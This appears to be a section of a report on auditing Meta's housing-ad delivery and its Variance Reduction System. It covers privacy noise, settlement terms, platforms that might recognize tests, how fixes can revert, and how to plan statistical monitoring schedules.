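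### The numbers that only Meta has

| What Meta keeps to itself | What outsiders can use instead | What they can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Bids, estimated action rates and quality scores | The makeup of the final audience | Whether the model's predictions or other advertisers' prices caused a skew |
| The VRS multiplier in each auction | Two copies of an ad, one with VRS | Whether VRS acted on a particular ad, and how strongly |
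| The eligible ratio | Match rates for uploaded lists, or an average over many ads | Whether an ad is just inside or just outside a limit |
| The price of showing an ad to each user | The average cost per person reached | Whether VRS pays a little more for everyone or a lot more for a few |
| The amount of privacy noise | Nothing | Whether a discrepancy is too large to be noise |

Access to the scores would help most in finding the cause of a skew. In the two earlier examples with the landlord's ad, most impressions went to group A, once because the model predicted more clicks from A and once because rivals bid more for B. These cases look alike from outside, but someone who could read the scores would see 7 cents for group A and 5 for group B in the first case, and 6 cents for both in the second. The scores would also show whether a fix had removed the cause or was only correcting for it.

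Imana and colleagues see no way to estimate the baseline more precisely from outside. Their figure can't account for how far the settlement allows each ad to deviate from the baseline, or for the errors in BISG. Meta could close part of this gap by telling advertisers the eligible ratio of their own ads. For gender this should be easy, since Meta already reports the gender of an ad's viewers.

The missing prices make it hard to judge whether VRS has to cost as much as it does. Suppose an ad reaches 1,000 people for $20 without VRS and 902 with it. Each person may have cost about 0.2 cents more to reach. Or 850 people may have cost the usual 2 cents each and the other 52 nearly 6 cents each, in which case a smaller multiplier might give almost the same balance for less money. Guidehouse couldn't have distinguished these two possibilities either, because Meta sent it no cost data.

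### Noise of unknown size

Differential privacy is a method of releasing totals while revealing very little about any one record. Suppose an ad's running count of impressions to Black users rises from 40 to 41 when one more person sees the ad. Anyone who watched the count and knew who had just seen the ad would learn how Meta had classified that person's race. Adding a random number to the count hides the change. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means better privacy and more noise. Adding or removing one record changes the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance called delta (δ). With an ε of 0.1 that factor is 1.11, so the result reveals almost nothing about the record.

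Timmaraju and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the noise. Its square root is the noise's typical size for a count that one impression changes by 1:

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Meta adds fresh noise to each batch of k impressions and then sums the batches. After N batches, the typical error in the total is σ√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each batch. But Imana and colleagues report that Meta has not disclosed k or the privacy parameter ε in its documents about VRS or to the reviewer.

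The table shows how much the typical error in one group's share of an ad's impressions depends on these two numbers. The figures come from a new calculation for an ad with 1,500 impressions, split evenly between two groups, with δ set at 1 in 100,000.

| ε | Batches of 500 impressions | Batches of 100 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 points | 1.0 point |
| 0.5 | 0.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.1 | 4.0 points | 8.8 points |

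Suppose an auditor measures a group's share of an ad's impressions and gets a figure 8 points away from Meta's. Noise can't plausibly explain the difference under the settings in the top row, but under those in the bottom right corner it would produce a difference that large more than a third of the time. As long as nobody outside knows the settings, Meta can attribute the discrepancy to noise and the auditor can't show otherwise. Imana and colleagues call this "a layer of plausible deniability", and point out that it would also weaken Guidehouse's findings if Guidehouse ran its own experiments.

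Noise is a weaker excuse over many ads, though, because it averages zero. Across 100 ads of this kind, even an 8.8-point error shrinks to about 0.9 points in the average share. A discrepancy of several points that always favors the same group therefore can't be noise, provided that Meta draws the noise at random. (This works for the groups' shares but not for delivery variance, which measures only the size of each gap and not its direction, so errors can't cancel.) To check the randomness, Imana and colleagues recommend that future settlements require Meta to certify how it applies differential privacy.

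Noise can also create a real imbalance, because VRS relies on the noisy counts. If noise makes it look as though women have had too many impressions, VRS will favor men. The risk is greatest for small groups. With an ε of 0.5 and batches of 100, the typical error in a group's count is about 38 impressions, which is 4% of the count for a group with 900 impressions and 25% for a group with 150.

The noise has a reasonable privacy justification. A file of estimated races for most American adults would be sensitive even where the estimates were wrong, and Meta's engineers built VRS to work when the model has no access to any individual's group. An earlier Meta report says the aim is to "prevent reidentification". Imana and colleagues object that BISG is a public method, so anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same estimate, and that only the reviewer receives the counts,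 presumably under strict legal terms. Their argument is strong for the race estimate but weaker for the fact that a particular person saw a particular ad, which nobody can work out from a surname.

Neither side's argument in this dispute is a reason for Meta to hide ε. The privacy guarantee holds even against someone who knows exactly how the noise was generated, and specialists in differential privacy advise organizations to publish their settings. Publishing ε would not harm users, and auditors could use it to judge which discrepancies to take seriously.

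### Controls that Meta can change

Black-box audits also depend on Meta's tools for advertisers, which Meta changes for its own reasons. Meta's *2025 Out-of-cycle changes*, a log for developers, records several changes that affect auditors.

Since June 10, 2025, an ordinary query for reach broken down by group returns nothing if its start date is more than 13 months back. Developers can still request the older figures through a slower background process. In January 2026, Meta limited hourly results and breakdowns of other counts of unique people to 13 months, and breakdowns by how often people saw an ad to six months. The log lists no workaround for these later limits. These rules don't block a new audit, but anyone planning to compare an ad's results before and after a repair should download the pre-repair results at the time.

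Smaller changes to Meta's ad platform can also disrupt audits. In January 2025 Meta replaced the "credit" category with a broader one for financial products and services, so nobody can repeat the test of credit ads under the original label. In August 2025 it added a second set of media markets, from Comscore, to its location targeting, while keeping the older markets available. Auditors infer race from the market in which a person saw an ad, so they would need a new method if Meta dropped the older markets from its reports.

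A more serious change may be coming. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements*, reported that Meta had told some advertisers they would no longer be able to exclude placements, such as Facebook's search results, or whole apps. Despite the headline, Meta had only announced the change, and it gave no date. If the change goes ahead, the optimizer could show one ad of a pair mainly on Instagram and the other mainly on Facebook. Any resulting gap would still be skew, since the delivery system caused it, but the auditor would find it harder to tell whether the system had sorted the ads by person or by app.

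Paired ads also need content that stays fixed, and Meta's AI features can alter an ad after the advertiser has designed it. The online bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody at the company had made, because an account update had switched on a generative AI feature. In *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, Rijo (2026) reports that the trade publication Adweek read Meta's new terms as making advertisers "solely responsible" for such edits, even when Meta turned the feature on. Rijo could not check the quoted passages against Meta's own text. As described, the clause covers liability and gives Meta no new technical power.

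The edits Meta's AI makes to ads are a problem for auditors. Pictures strongly affected who saw Ali and colleagues' ads, so if the AI adds a picture to only one ad in a pair, that picture could account for the whole difference in who sees the two ads. Bookshop.org was able to turn the AI features off. Auditors should do the same, then save copies of each ad as users see it.

### When a system recognizes the test

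Everything so far assumes that a test ad gets the same treatment as a real one. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case in which a similar assumption was wrong. US regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a standard sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test.

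In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from two Volkswagen models as they drove them on ordinary roads. The results, published in May 2014, showed nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars that December for a repair. California's regulator then tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the repair had made little difference. Laboratory tests alone would have passed the cars both before and after the repair. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next year's diesels without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted to using software that reduced emissions during tests.

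A platform that can tell audit queries from ordinary ones can answer the audit queries fairly and the rest however it likes. The auditor then receives the same data an honest platform would have supplied, so no statistical method can distinguish the two platforms, whatever the sample size.

A platform can pass an outside test without fixing the behavior even if it recognizes only some of the test ads. Suppose the true gap between two kinds of ads is 10 points, and the platform recognizes 80% of test ads and delivers those evenly. The average measured gap is then 2 points, which is within a 5-point margin, and buying more impressions only makes the wrong verdict more certain. The average stays above the margin only if the platform recognizes fewer than half of the test ads.

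Meta could have picked out the ads that tested VRS without much difficulty, because they ran for one day, had identical small budgets and carried housing labels despite advertising golf and hair products. No evidence suggests that Meta looked for them. But a system can treat unusual cases differently without anyone intending it. For example, VRS has less time to correct a one-day test ad than a month-long apartment ad.

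Auditors can make their tests harder to recognize by copying the budgets, running times and targeting of real housing ads, or by persuading landlords to let them study real campaigns. Recording the ads that ordinary people see would be the closest match to the Volkswagen road test.

### Four ways to see more

In their 2021 study of job ads, Imana and colleagues argued that third parties must be able to audit ad platforms, because society shouldn't rely only on the platforms or on federal commissions with limited capabilities. Each proposal for giving outsiders better access still requires trust, but in a different party.

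| Kind of access | What it could verify | Whom one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Platform-supported auditing | Whether the model scores an ad higher for one group | The platform, to use the same model for auditors as in real auctions |
| Data from users | Which real ads people in each group saw | The volunteers, and whoever stores their data |
| Researcher access under EU law | Delivery, prices and internal test results in the EU | The platform, to supply complete data, and the regulator that approves requests |
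| An auditor inside the company | Raw records, settings such as ε, and the counts behind a compliance figure | The auditor, because most of the evidence stays confidential |

*Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2023) proposes **platform-supported auditing**, in which the platform gives auditors the output of the algorithms that rank content, in a form that protects individual users. For ads, it suggests sharing the values that go into an ad's total value. In the landlord's case, an auditor who supplied the ad and an audience of known makeup would receive estimates of about 3% for group A and 2% for group B. That would separate prediction from price, which no black-box audit has fully done. It wouldn't show how rival bids or VRS then affected delivery, so equal estimates wouldn't prove equal delivery. The platform would also know that every query came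 from an auditor, the same weakness that Volkswagen exploited.

**Data from users.** Volunteers can install software that records the ads they see, and can state their own race and gender, so nobody has to estimate them. Because these are real ads on ordinary accounts, it is much harder for the platform to give them special treatment. The main weakness is that few volunteers see any one ad. If 1,000 of a city's million users volunteer and a housing ad reaches 2,000 people there, about two volunteers will see it. That is too few to score a single ad, although the method could compare thousands of ads together. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and a browser extension records nothing from a phone app. The platform can also interfere. In August 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads this way, saying they had broken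 its privacy rules.

**Researcher access under EU law.** Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to their data. A researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, which for Meta is Ireland. The project must study a systemic risk in the EU, such as discrimination, or how well a platform's measures against such a risk work. The researcher must be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and show that the data will be safe. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform may ask for changes if it lacks the data or if releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator decides whether to grant them.

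This route became available on October 29, 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules came into force. The rules list advertising prices and the results of internal A/B tests as examples of data that researchers can request, and both would fill gaps in the Meta case. Researchers could also use Article 40 to request Meta's own delivery figures and follow up the French and Dutch findings on job ads. Article 40 would be less useful for checking VRS, because Meta built VRS for ads in the US and BISG works only with US census data. Researchers may also wait a long time for data they have a legal right to request. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it too burdensome for researchers to get even public data, which a separate part of Article 40 covers.

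### An auditor inside the company

Meta's most recent large settlement in the US gives an auditor far more access than Guidehouse had. The states had accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to hook teenagers and of misleading the public about the risks, which Meta denied. The agreement sets a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers and blocks their use between midnight and 6 a.m.

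A court approved Meta's settlement with the states on August 26, 2026, the same day that the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) described it as proposed and subject to court approval. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) and Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* both confirm the approval, and Law360 reports that the judgment covered 29 states. The wider agreement lists 51 states and territories, according to PPC Land's *meta blocks teens from facebook and instagram after two hours a day* (2026), and each must have its own consent judgment before Meta starts paying that state or territory.

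A committee of up to six attorneys general chooses the auditor jointly with Meta, which pays the auditor's reasonable costs. The deadline was October 26, 2026, and neither side appears to have announced a name. The auditor can see raw data, internal documents and Meta's systems, and can question its staff, as long as the request is reasonably relevant. If the two sides can't agree on a work plan, the auditor sets one. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) adds that the auditor can take concerns directly to the states.

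Under one of the terms, the daily limit applies to a person, not an account, so Meta has to detect when a teenager has several accounts and give the auditor yearly data on how well its detection works. An outsider with a few test accounts could check whether the limit applies to those accounts, but could not measure how many real teenagers get around it. In the housing case, an auditor with the same powers could have read ε and k, recalculated eligible ratios from raw impressions, and compared the ads that missed the limit with those that met it.

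Meta can still withhold legally privileged documents, though it must describe what it withheld and why. This exception may prove important, since Law360 reports that the judge raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege. Meta must write a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. The settlement also forbids Meta from making misleading claims about how well its safety features work, but PPC Land notes that the audit expressly excludes this ban. So the audit wouldn't cover an announcement that a problem is fixed, even if it covered the fix itself.

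The audits are also limited in time. The auditor reports once a year, and the job ends 120 days after the fifth report, while most of Meta's obligations last ten years. Each final report comes out about three months after the period it covers, once Meta has had 30 days to comment on a draft.

Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the actual data. The auditor must publish a summary of each report, without confidential material. Guidehouse had much less access than the new auditor will have, but its detailed results were published, so outside researchers could recalculate and criticize its figures. They won't be able to do that with a summary. A better settlement would combine the new auditor's access with a duty to publish the methods, the main counts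 and the size of any noise.

Even an auditor with full access depends on records that the company's own systems produce. Imana and colleagues suggest that test ads would strengthen an official review. To check these records, the auditor could secretly place housing ads through ordinary accounts, for audiences of known race and gender, and later look them up in Meta's records. If 59 such ads, chosen to resemble a random sample of housing ads, all had correct entries, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the entries for housing ads were correct. Meta could not prepare for the check unless it could recognize the ads.

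## Detecting the return of the behavior after a promise or settlement

An audit describes a system on the days when the auditor tested it. Meta keeps changing its delivery system, and its duties under the housing settlement ended on June 27, 2026, so a good result from 2024 is weak evidence about who sees housing ads now. Anyone checking whether a repair has lasted has to keep testing and, if the skew reappears, needs some idea of why.

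### How a fixed behavior comes back

Reversion, the return of a behavior after it had been reduced, can happen in several ways, and some apparent cases aren't reversion at all:

- **The owner switches the fix off**, or applies it to fewer ads.
- **The model changes around the fix.** If a new click model scores two groups further apart, VRS's fixed bid multiplier will win fewer of the auctions it needs to win.
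- **The optimizer works around the limit.** The measured number stays within its target while the harm grows somewhere that the number doesn't cover. Nobody has to intend this.
- **The fix never worked**, and nobody checked until long after the announcement.

Running an ad with and without the fix helps tell these apart, especially if someone ran the same comparison at launch. In this invented example, Black users receive 43% of the eligible audience's impressions. The first four columns of figures give their share of the ad's impressions, and the last gives their share of the people it reached.

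| What happened | Launch, fix off | Launch, fix on | Now, fix off | Now, fix on | People reached now, fix on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fix still works | 30% | 43% | 30% | 43% | 43% |
| The owner switched it off | 30% | 43% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| The model changed | 30% | 43% | 20% | 33% | 33% |
| The optimizer works around the limit | 30% | 43% | 30% | 43% | 33% |
| The fix never worked | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

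A fix that the owner has switched off gives the same results today as one that never worked. An auditor can tell them apart only with a measurement from the time of launch. For VRS, the on/off experiments by Imana and colleagues provide an early measurement. An auditor can detect a workaround only by measuring something that the owner's target leaves out, such as the number of people reached.

Model changes are the hardest to identify. Suppose the fix now raised the Black share of an ad's audience from 30% to 36%, a smaller increase than before. The engineers might have weakened the fix, a new model might have made it less effective, or other advertisers might be competing harder for Black users. An outsider could show that the effect had shrunk, but not why. And if Meta switched VRS off only for large campaigns, a $20 test ad would show no change at all.

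### Five promises that outsiders checked

In October 2016, ProPublica bought a discriminatory housing ad on Facebook, which led the company to promise a technical solution. In February 2017, Facebook announced tools, including machine learning, to recognize housing, job and credit ads and stop advertisers from excluding people by race. That November, ProPublica bought dozens of rental housing ads that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every one, nearly all within minutes, and blamed a technical failure for the missing review. There seems to have been no public test between February and November, so the tools may have worked for a while and then broken, or they may never have worked on ads like these.

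On October 28, 2020, Mark Zuckerberg told a Senate committee that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups. The Markup, another investigative newsroom, was paying a national panel of users to share what Facebook showed them. It reported on January 19, 2021 that political groups were among the 100 groups Facebook recommended most often to the panel in December. Facebook later told Senator Ed Markey that this happened because of technical problems in identifying political groups. If so, the fix had never fully worked. Both this fix and the 2017 tools relied on software to decide which items the rule covered, and both apparently failed at that step. VRS has a similar weakness, because it can correct a housing ad only if the advertiser declares it or Meta recognizes it.

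A fix can also fail from the start. In mid-January 2026, after an outcry over sexualized images of real people, xAI announced limits on what its chatbot Grok would do with photographs. Nine Reuters reporters tested the limits with clothed photos of themselves and each other. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but a Z-test for two proportions gives 1.64, just short of the usual one-sided threshold of 1.645. The limits may have started to work, or the drop may be chance, but Grok still produced sexualized images in most of the later tests.

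In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos containing harmful misinformation. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*, collected more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months, starting from over 1,000 popular news and information channels, and used a classifier to identify conspiracy videos. In their data, recommendations of these videos fell to a low in May 2019 and then rose again. By early 2020 they were only about 40% less common than when YouTube made its announcement.

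The researchers could see the rebound because they began measuring before the fix and continued afterward. A single test in early 2020 would have shown an improvement of 40% and missed the larger improvement before it. But the researchers couldn't tell from their data what caused the rebound. YouTube may have changed its model, or the videos' makers may have learned to get around the constraint by avoiding whatever the system was demoting. The researchers also collected recommendations without logging in, so they couldn't measure what YouTube showed to people with a history of watching such videos.

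Around the US election of November 2020, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed to limit false claims about voter fraud, and later withdrew them. This is the clearest case of a company withdrawing a fix, because Meta had described the changes as temporary. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) found that the share of views going to untrustworthy news sources fell by about a quarter while the changes were in place. The changes overlapped with an experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023), which found that Facebook's usual feed showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes contributed to that result, so readers could have mistaken a temporary improvement for the feed's normal behavior. An auditor who tests a platform while it is under unusual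 scrutiny could make the same mistake.

### What happened to VRS after June 2026

The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) limited all its main protections to the agreement's term, including the injunction, the reports every four months and the court's jurisdiction. Meta's duty to keep the information it had given the reviewer ended at the same time, so the best record of how VRS performed may also be lost. Since June 27, 2026, the agreement no longer stops Meta from changing VRS or turning it off, or requires it to report doing so.

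There is little public evidence about what Meta has done since then:

- **Meta's statements.** In July 2026, the post in which Austin announced VRS was still online and still described the system in the present tense. But Meta had last updated it in December 2023, and it says nothing about plans for after the settlement.
- **Meta's rules for advertisers.** Meta's *Discriminatory Practices*, the ad policy in force in November 2026, still requires advertisers to declare housing ads and use approved targeting options. It covers what advertisers may do and doesn't mention delivery, so it would read the same whether VRS was running or not.
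- **The court docket.** As of November 3, 2025, the last entry in the Justice Department's case against Meta was the judge's approval of the targets in January 2023. Neither side had asked to extend or change the agreement by then. This copy of the docket is too old to rule out a filing in 2026.
- **Audits.** The latest published review by Guidehouse covers May to August 2024. No outside experiment on VRS seems to have taken place since the agreement expired.

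None of this shows whether VRS still runs as it did before June 27, and the lack of news doesn't mean Meta has stopped using it. Meta has some record of using VRS voluntarily. It extended the system to US job and credit ads, and in October 2023 it announced that it would do the same for housing and employment ads in Canada by the end of the month. But VRS makes ads more expensive per person reached, which gives Meta a commercial reason to weaken it. A test is still needed, because neither Meta's record nor its incentive shows how VRS runs now.

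According to Meta's developer guide, advertisers could still choose the housing category in May 2026, and the November policy still refers to it, so an auditor could repeat the comparison between declared and undeclared copies. Four of the six original ads, for golf, a hair product and two universities, avoid the problem of Meta's newer category for financial products. Running both copies of each of these ads on three audiences, at $20 per copy, would cost $480. If the declared copies again reached an audience close to the eligible one and the undeclared copies didn't, VRS or something very similar would still be working on small campaigns.

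### Who would act if the skew returned

The US government's promise not to sue Meta over these practices also lasted only for the agreement's term. The settlement released Meta from claims the government had as of June 27, 2022, so it appears free to sue over ad delivery that occurred after that date.

Whether it would is less clear. Skew that nobody programmed fits most naturally under disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever its intent. Federal agencies have been abandoning this theory. The Transportation Department withdrew its disparate impact rule in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department withdrew its own in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Neither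 rule covers housing. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate impact claims, so private groups and states can still bring them. On September 17, 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in housing (NFHA, 2026).

Complaints are unlikely to give much warning. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* counts 20,805 housing discrimination complaints handled by private groups and the Justice Department in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. The alliance warns against reading this as a fall in discrimination, since funding cuts had forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services. The Justice Department and HUD also refused to give it their data, for the first time since the series began in 1996. Even perfect complaint data would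 miss most skew in ad delivery, because people who never see an ad don't know they have anything to complain about.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Outsiders who want early warning therefore have to run their own ads on a schedule. The monitoring figures below are new calculations, based on the assumptions that impressions are independent and group shares are near 50%, and on the earlier cost of 1.3 cents per impression.

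Suppose an auditor runs one pair of ads each month, with 1,500 impressions per ad, and tests the gap at the 5% level. A returning gap of 5 percentage points would equal 2.74 standard errors, so the auditor would have about an 86% chance of detecting it in any given month.

But false alarms add up over repeated tests, just as they do over many pairs of ads. If there is no skew, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 tests is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Over four years of monthly tests it is 91%, so a platform that had kept its promise would very likely face a false accusation.

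The Bonferroni correction solves this, but for 12 tests it raises the threshold from 1.645 to 2.64 standard errors. The auditor then detects the 5-point gap in a given month only about 54% of the time. Restoring the 86% detection rate would take about 2,800 impressions per ad.

A cheaper approach is to treat a positive monthly result as a warning and check it. The auditor keeps the ordinary 5% threshold, but after each positive result runs a second pair of ads on a new audience, with 3,000 impressions per ad, and reports that the skew has returned only if both tests are positive. Without skew, both are positive in 0.25% of months, so the chance of a false report over a year is about 3%. With a 5-point gap, both are positive in about 85% of months. Each second test costs about $78, and a system without skew would need one every 20 months on average.

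These calculations assume the auditor tolerates no skew, which is too strict for a remedy like VRS that probably leaves some. If the auditor tolerates a 2-point gap and tests whether the actual gap is larger, they will detect a 5-point gap only about half the time in a month with 1,500 impressions per ad. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,400 impressions per ad.

### Tests that allow continuous checks

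A fixed schedule is hard to keep to. An auditor who sees a borderline result will want to buy more impressions, and one who sees a worrying result in the first week won't want to wait for the fourth. With an ordinary Z-test, extending the test or stopping it early in this way raises the rate of false alarms. If someone keeps adding data and testing the running total against 1.645, the test will eventually indicate skew even when there is none.

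*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that an auditor can check at any time. Applied to a pair of ads, it could work like this. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar, takes one impression from each ad, and bets 10% of the money that group A saw the second ad but not the first. If that is right, the money grows by 10%. If group A saw the first ad but not the second, it shrinks by 10%. If both impressions went to the same group, nothing changes. The auditor then repeats the bet with the next two impressions. (Meta reports totals and not the order of impressions, but the auditor can put each day's impressions in a random order.)

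Without skew, the auditor is as likely to win as to lose, so the expected amount of money stays at $1 however long the betting lasts. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. An auditor who raises the alarm at $20 can therefore check the results after every impression, with no fixed end date, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. With a 5-point gap, the auditor wins 27.6% of the bets, loses 22.6%, and reaches $20 after about 1,200 pairs of impressions on average, which is less than a month's supply.

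This simple version is poorly suited to monitoring a repair because the auditor usually loses money while there is no skew. The balance typically falls to about 2 cents after a month and practically nothing after six. If the 5-point gap returned in the seventh month, the auditor would need nearly seven more months to win back the losses and reach $20.

The auditor can avoid this by splitting the dollar into twelve equal parts and starting a new bet with one part each month. Each part has to grow 240-fold to reach $20, which takes about 2,200 pairs of impressions, or a month and a half, if the gap returns at the start of a month. The chance of a false alarm over the whole year is still at most 5%. The 10% bet suits a gap of about 5 points. Chugg and colleagues' method adjusts the bets to the data, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the size of the gap, though learning the right bet takes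 some time.

### How often to test

A fixed budget can pay for many small tests or a few large ones. In this table, the auditor buys 18,000 impressions per ad each year for about $470, and uses the Bonferroni correction to limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% a year. The delay is the time from when the skew returns, at a random moment between tests, to when a test detects it.

| Schedule | Impressions per ad in each test | Average delay for a 5-point gap | Average delay for a 3-point gap |
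|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1,500 | 1.4 months | 5.8 months |
| Quarterly | 4,500 | 1.5 months | 2.6 months |
| Yearly | 18,000 | 6 months | 6 months |

Quarterly tests detect the larger gap almost as quickly as monthly ones, and they detect the smaller gap much faster because monthly tests are too small to catch it reliably. The auditor should choose the dates at random within each quarter and keep them secret, since a platform that knew them could behave well only on those dates.

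The Meta settlement worked much more slowly. If Meta missed its targets in one period, it had to explain the likely cause and how it would respond, but formal dispute resolution over the targets was available only after two consecutive failures. Suppose VRS had broken on January 1, 2024, and Meta had missed the targets in both of the next two periods. Guidehouse completed its review of the second period on October 30. The government would then have had to give written notice and allow at least 60 days for talks, so the matter could not have reached the judge until the end of December. The government would have known about the problem from the first review in June, but people looking for homes would have gone without a court-ordered remedy for about a year.

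A fast alarm is less useful if it doesn't lead to a diagnosis. The regular tests can be simple pairs of housing ads, but after a confirmed alarm the auditor should run copies of the ads with and without the fix and compare the results with those from launch. Recording the number of people reached as well as impressions from the beginning would help, because a workaround may show up only in the number of people reached. Each round should cover several audiences and include a pair in a category that the fix doesn't cover, such as college ads, to show whether the whole delivery system has changed.

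### Whether oversight should have an end date

Meta's obligations expired after four years, regardless of the state of its delivery system. End dates like this have advantages. A company can plan around one and may refuse to settle without one. In Meta's case, the alternative to settling was a trial with an unpredictable outcome. An open-ended agreement can also lock in methods that become outdated. The housing settlement could change only if both sides asked the court together, so a permanent version might have kept the same impression-based targets in place for decades unless Meta agreed to better ones.

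Permanent oversight also burdens both the company and the government. Meta paid Guidehouse's fees and would have had to keep preparing data every four months. It might also have improved its ad system more slowly if each change risked a missed target. Government lawyers would have had to read every review, even during long periods when nothing went wrong.

The fixed date of June 27, 2026 has no connection to the problem. VRS corrects skew without removing its causes, and the date didn't remove them either. Meta's good record also doesn't show that the risk is over. Meta met its targets in all five periods with published results, but if each period had the same independent chance of a failure, five passes in a row would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as 45%. Even if Meta also passed the five later periods whose results aren't public, the upper limit would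 be 26%. All these results also come from a time when Meta knew that a reviewer was checking.

The agreement could have let Meta stop paying for full reviews after four years while still requiring cheaper measures: publishing its coverage figures once a year, keeping the underlying data for a few years, and giving notice before weakening VRS or turning it off. The notice requirement alone would have let outsiders know whether Meta had weakened VRS or turned it off, which they now have to find out with test ads. Ebadolahi's minimum standards for such remedies include independent audits but don't address how long the remedy or the audits should last. Meta's 2026 settlement with the states has a related gap, since its audits end years before most of its obligations do.

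A company also needs a way to be released from oversight, or it would have little reason to fix the underlying model. Each year, it could leave the corrective system off for a small random sample of ads, accepting that those ads may be skewed. If the sampled ads stayed within the margin for several consecutive years, the company would have good evidence that it no longer needed the corrective system, and a court could let the remaining duties lapse. If they didn't, the results would show how much skew would return when oversight ended.
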